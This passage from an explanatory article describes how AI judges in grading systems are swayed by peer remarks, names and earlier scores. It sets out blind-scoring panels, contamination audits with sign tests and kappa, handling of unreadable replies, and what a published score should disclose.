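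Self-review fixed only 28 of the 106 authority cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong, while the warning fixed 62. In a typical failure, the judge identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still reported no bias in its verdict. Self-review also requires extra model calls. An advantage is that it can work without naming the bias, but a general request to look for "any systematic bias" raised Claude's accuracy on the authority test by only two points.

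Cai and colleagues tested five prompt changes on ten judges that read persuasive explanations of answers about images. The two most effective changes were telling the judge to be conservative, which raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 25%, and having the judge answer the question itself first, which raised it by 13%. These appear to be relative increases, so a rejection rate of 30% would rise to 37.5% with the first change and 33.9% with the second. The effects varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

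A prompt in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tells the judge to make up its own mind before looking at what others think. The judge can't follow that order, because the model receives the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so the others' opinions can affect everything it writes. The same paper describes DeepSeek-R1 starting with an independent assessment and then gradually shifting toward the majority as it reasons. On one dataset, false claims about majority opinion lowered that model's accuracy from 73% to 37%. A system can enforce the order by first asking for a verdict in a separate call that leaves out the others' opinions.

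An instruction is a poor substitute for removing an unnecessary remark. When a remark has to stay, adding an instruction is reasonable, provided the developer tests it on the same judge and task.

### A five-judge panel with one serious objection

The experiments described above tested each measure separately, but the measures can work together, as in the following example. Suppose five judges score a program that merges two lists of customers, and one judge reports that the program loses records.

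**Step 1 is blind scoring.** The system gives each judge the task, the program and the rubric, but not any earlier scores or the name of the model that wrote the program. Each judge works in a new conversation. The scores are 7, 7, 8, 6 and 1, and the system stores them with the judges' reasons. The provisional score is the median, 7.

In step 2, the system flags any claim that would change the result if it were true, however many judges made it. Here, the judge that gave a 1 writes that the program "destroys data whenever two customers have the same name", and none of the others mentions this. The system shouldn't use the median or a comparison with the other votes to decide whether to keep the claim, since both would discard it as a minority view.

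**Step 3: turning the claim into a test.** The system removes the dramatic wording and the judge's score, leaving a testable question: if two customers have the same name, does the merged list contain both? It then runs the program with two customers named Ana Silva who have different customer numbers. The system doesn't show the claim to the other judges during the test.

**Step 4: act on the result.** There are three possible outcomes.

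| Test result | What the judges see | Score to report |
|---|---|---|
| One customer is missing | The test input and output | Median of new scores |
| Both customers are present | Nothing further | 7 |
| The test can't run | Nothing yet | 7, marked as provisional |

If a customer is missing, all five judges score the program again in new conversations, where they see the test input and output. The system doesn't tell them who raised the issue or how anyone scored before. Suppose they give 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1, for a median of 2. The drop from 7 to 2 isn't contamination if the defect warrants a five-point deduction, because the judges have seen good evidence of it. If the rubric caps programs that lose data at 2, the system can apply that rule and skip the second round.

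If both customers are present, the specific claim has failed this test. The system leaves the other four scores unchanged and keeps the claim out of the prompts for those scores. The median is 7 with or without the score of 1, so it doesn't matter whether the system keeps that score. The developer may still want to test another pair of names, since one successful test can't rule out every version of the defect.

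**Step 5: deal with a claim that remains unchecked.** The test may be impossible to run, perhaps because the program needs a database that the system can't reach. The system can then ask each of the other four judges what the program does when two customers have the same name, without mentioning the reported defect. This question should sway them much less than a claim would, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The claim becomes more credible if any of the four independently finds the same problem and less credible if none does, though they may all have missed the same line of code.

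The developer now has to decide whether a person should look at the program. Suppose the review takes ten minutes, and the defect would take five hours to repair if the program were released with it. The review is worth the time if the chance that the claim is true exceeds 10/300, or about 3%. A lone judge's objection can easily meet that threshold even if most such objections turn out to be wrong.

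In **step 6**, the system reports the provisional score of 7 together with the unresolved claim. Until somebody checks the claim, the score can't trigger a release by itself. Most programs will need none of these later steps. If one in ten needs six additional model calls, the average rises from 5 calls per program to 5.6.

In this example, the program deserves about 7 if the claim is false and about 2 if it is true, so reporting the mean of 5.8 as a compromise between the four judges and the fifth would be wrong in both cases.

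## How to test a grading system for contamination

Hiding names, filtering remarks or adding a warning can work well with one judge and badly with another. A developer who has taken one of these measures can run an audit to find out how much contamination remains. The audit requires a few hundred items of the kind the system normally scores, three runs of the judge and some simple arithmetic.

### Three runs of the same items

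Suppose a judge passes or fails answers after reading a remark by another model. For the audit, the developer takes 200 answers and writes a remark for each, calling 100 of them correct and the other 100 wrong. The developer picks at random which answers get which remark. The judge then scores every answer three times, always in a new conversation:

- In the blind run, the judge sees the task, the answer and the rubric.
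- In the repeat run, it sees exactly the same text again.
- In the informed run, it also sees the remark.

Random remarks carry no information about the answers, so any overall shift toward them is contamination. They are also unrelated to the judge's blind verdicts. If the developer wrote every remark to contradict the blind verdict, as in some of the experiments with challenges, every change would count as a change toward the remark, including changes the judge would have made without it.

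The repeat run shows how many verdicts change when the input stays the same. A control is needed even when the judge's randomness is set to zero. The judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* ran at zero and still changed more than 10% of their verdicts on the second look without peers, probably in part because the prompt was worded differently. If the informed prompt in an audit includes a request to reconsider, or is much longer than the blind prompt, the developer should add a fourth run with the same request and a neutral note of the same length.

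The judge also has to stay the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model was clearly stricter or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian exam. If a provider replaced the model between the blind and informed runs, the developer could mistake the shift for contamination. Mixing the runs in random order prevents this, because an update would then affect both kinds about equally. Sunkavalli also recommends rescoring a fixed set of items on a schedule. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

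### A worked example

Suppose the audit produces these results:

| Run compared with the blind run | Changes toward the remark | Changes away from it | All changes | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 8 | 6 | 14 | 1 point |
| Informed run | 24 | 6 | 30 | 9 points |

The judge saw no remarks in the repeat run, so its eight changes "toward the remark" match the remarks only by coincidence.

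The net shift is the number of changes toward the remark minus the number away from it, divided by the number of items. For the informed run, this is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points. If the remarks had no effect, the informed run would just be one more blind run, and a change would be equally likely in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 in 30 tosses is

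2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0014

or about 1 in 700. Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 30. Statisticians call this a sign test. The remarks therefore almost certainly had some effect, but its size is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 14 points.

An audit of 50 answers would probably have missed the effect. At the same rates, about six verdicts would change toward the remark and one or two away from it, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 happens by chance 29% of the time. Scoring the same 50 answers four times is less informative than scoring 200 different answers, because a judge usually gives the same answer the same verdict each time. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

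In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) use the same calculation, called the "exact McNemar test", to compare different judges on the same items. They also correct for the number of comparisons. An audit of several judges and several kinds of remark needs this correction too, because in 18 tests of remarks that have no effect, about one result would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each probability by the number of tests, and the result in the example would still be below the threshold (0.0014 × 18 ≈ 0.026). For larger audits, UK AISI's *Skewed Score* proposes a regression model that estimates the judges' biases together with the answer to the main research question.

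### Why the total and the average mislead

The 30 changed verdicts out of 200 (15%) can't all be attributed to the remarks, because 14 verdicts changed in the repeat run, which had no remarks. The total also doesn't show the direction of the changes. It would be the same for a judge that made 15 changes in each direction, which would show no pull toward the remarks.

The code judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in the full debate and in each of its three control conditions. But they ended up unanimous far more often after the full debate than after random verdicts, a difference that the totals alone don't show.

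The average score can hide the effect completely. In the example, suppose that 12 of the 24 changes toward the remark were from fail to pass, on answers the remark called correct, and the other 12 were from pass to fail. If the six changes away from the remark also split evenly, 15 answers rose and 15 fell, so the pass rate is the same as in the blind run even though the remarks changed which answers passed. Averaging over judges can also hide the effect, since some judges react to their peers in opposite directions, so the audit should report each judge separately.

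Testing with random remarks measures how easily remarks change a judge's verdicts, but a developer may also want to know whether the system's real remarks do more good than harm. To find out, the developer can test real remarks on items whose correct verdict is known, then count how many of the changed verdicts are corrections and how many are new errors. If 18 of 30 changes were corrections and 12 were new errors, the remarks raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, and removing them might make the system worse. But a split at least that uneven would occur 36% of the time even if corrections and errors were equally likely, so the developer would need more items before deciding.

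### Checking the scale with known answers

A judge that passes every answer would show no changes in any run, but its scores would be worthless. The audit therefore also has to test whether the judge can tell good work from bad.

Guerra and colleagues did this by giving their judges two extra answers to each of 1,500 questions, one known to be correct and one known to be wrong. The table shows the results for their four open judges, on a scale from 1 to 5.

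| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

When the judges had no reference answer to compare against, they gave more than a quarter of the correct answers a 3 or less. They also scored everything else in the experiment without a reference answer.

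The statistical model did not reveal this weakness. Guerra and colleagues estimated each judge's reaction to its peers with a model fitted by several long random searches. The model converged almost perfectly, meaning that the searches settled on nearly the same estimates. Convergence only shows that the estimates reflect the ratings, so the model will produce stable, precise-looking estimates even if the ratings barely separate right from wrong. A developer can check for this problem by setting aside a small group of items of known quality and reporting how well the judge separates the good from the bad.

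The experiment itself applied this check incompletely. Guerra and colleagues fixed the ends of the quality scale using ratings made with the correct answer in view, but the judges rated the other answers without it. This makes the estimates of answer quality harder to interpret. It matters less for the finding that peers changed the scores, because that finding comes from comparing two ratings of the same answer by the same judge.

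The known items must include plenty of bad work. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on checking feedback. Taken together, the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of 96% and 25% checks 1,000 items, of which people have found 900 valid and 100 invalid. It agrees with people on 889 items, which is a high rate, but a judge that accepted everything would agree on 900.

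Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge accepts 93.9% of the items and people accept 90%, so they would agree by chance on about 85% of items (0.939 × 0.9 + 0.061 × 0.1). That gives a kappa of 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that accepted everything would score 0. The correction is often large. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than simple agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations.

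Leniency can also hide contamination. If a judge already accepts nearly everything, a remark praising the work can change few of its verdicts, so an audit on mostly valid items could miss the effect of false praise.

If people supply the correct verdicts, they should work blind too. A column in the Hindustan Times, *Human gold standards are built, not given*, describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled items with or without a model's suggestion. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and pulled their labels toward the model's. The same model then appeared to perform better when tested against those labels. A developer who let people see the judge's scores first could wrongly conclude that a contaminated judge agrees well with humans.

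### Items that drop out

Some replies contain no readable verdict. Leaving those items out can skew the results, because they often differ from the rest.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* started with 600 programs and permanently dropped any that received an unreadable reply from at least one of the seven judges. After one round of debate, 277 had been dropped. The blind vote had been one vote from flipping on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others.

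The experimenter compared the same 323 programs before and after the debate and found that unanimous verdicts rose from 38.7% to 93.8%, an increase of 55.1 points. Comparing all 600 programs before the debate with the 323 that remained afterwards would have overstated the increase as 68.8 points, because unanimity across all 600 started at 25.0%.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. The experimenter repeated the analysis without this judge, and disagreement again fell sharply. But the repeat covered only 298 programs, compared with 291 in the main results, so it was also missing most of the contested programs.

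A few lost items can make an audit inconclusive. Suppose the developer in the worked example had started with 220 answers, and the judge's replies to the 20 extra ones had been unreadable in the informed run. If none of those 20 verdicts would have changed, the net shift is 8.2 points. If all of them would have moved toward the remark, it is 17.3 points, and if all would have moved away, it is −0.9. Neither extreme is likely, but the developer can't assume that the missing items behaved like the others. It is better to rerun unreadable items, perhaps with more room for the reply, and report how many remain unreadable in each run.

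Replacing an unreadable verdict with a default one is worse, because it can create changes that no judge made. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better. If their software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A", and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision.

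Debate may have caused that rise, but so may the way the software handled unreadable replies. Suppose it couldn't read 40% of the first replies and recorded the default "A" for each, which was right half the time. If the judges' actual verdicts were right 90% of the time, whether readable or not, and all of them became readable after debate, accuracy would rise by 16 points even if no judge changed a verdict. Yang and colleagues hadn't saved the replies or recorded which ones the software could read, so they couldn't work out how much of the rise was real. They present it as a reason to keep better records, not as evidence for debate.

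### What to record

Yang and colleagues propose a minimum record for any evaluation that uses AI judges. It includes the number of valid items, the number with readable verdicts, and the rules for handling ties and unreadable replies. They also ask for two bias tests, one that swaps the order of the responses and one that pads a response with harmless text. For panels, they want the number of judges and the correlation between the judges' errors. For debates, they want every raw reply and intermediate verdict.

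This would catch many faults, but testers also need the complete prompt for every score. Without it, they can't tell whether the judge saw an earlier verdict or a peer's remark.

Reading the complete prompt also shows when a judge was given too little information. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese report on lessons that Google published on 16 October 2026, describes a test of an AI agent with 11 prompts. Because the judge was given only the agent's final reply, it failed three runs that had met the criterion. An agent might have checked a command before running it, as the criterion required, without mentioning this in the reply. When a criterion concerns what an agent did, the record of its actions is part of the work being graded, so blind scoring should hide other models' opinions but not that record.

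### Google's three checks

In October 2026, Google also published a three-part method for auditing judges, described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). First, the developer has the judge score the same output several times, since large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Next, the developer compares the judge's scores with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, the developer assigns each criterion to a separate judge and has at least two different models score the same output.

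These are sensible checks, but a contaminated judge could pass all of them. Dutta and Moharir found that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still abandon half of them when somebody objects. A comparison with human experts will miss the problem if the judge works blind in the test but reads other models' remarks in normal use. Two models that have read the same false claim may agree because of it. The developer should therefore run each check twice, once blind and once with everything the judge sees in normal use.

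Some evidence supports giving each criterion to a separate judge. When a judge scores several criteria in one reply, a good impression on one can raise the scores for the others. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call halved this effect.

Splitting a rubric can also make judges stricter. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge a chatbot's reply that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The judge found that the reply broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but not when given the same rule within a long rulebook. Nearly all the inconsistencies they found were of this kind, and the inconsistencies became more common as the rulebook grew. An audit should therefore use the same number of criteria in every run, and a developer who splits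 a rubric should repeat the audit afterwards.

### What a published score should disclose

- The exact version of each judge, the dates of scoring, and the full prompt, including any names, earlier scores, remarks or reference answers.
- Each judge's results separately, along with the rule for combining them.
- The number of items at the start, the number with readable verdicts in each run, and the treatment of ties and unreadable replies.
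- The number of verdicts that changed in each direction between two blind runs and between blind and informed scoring, with an interval for the net shift.
- How well each judge separated work known to be good from work known to be bad under the conditions of actual use, and whether the people who supplied the correct verdicts worked blind.
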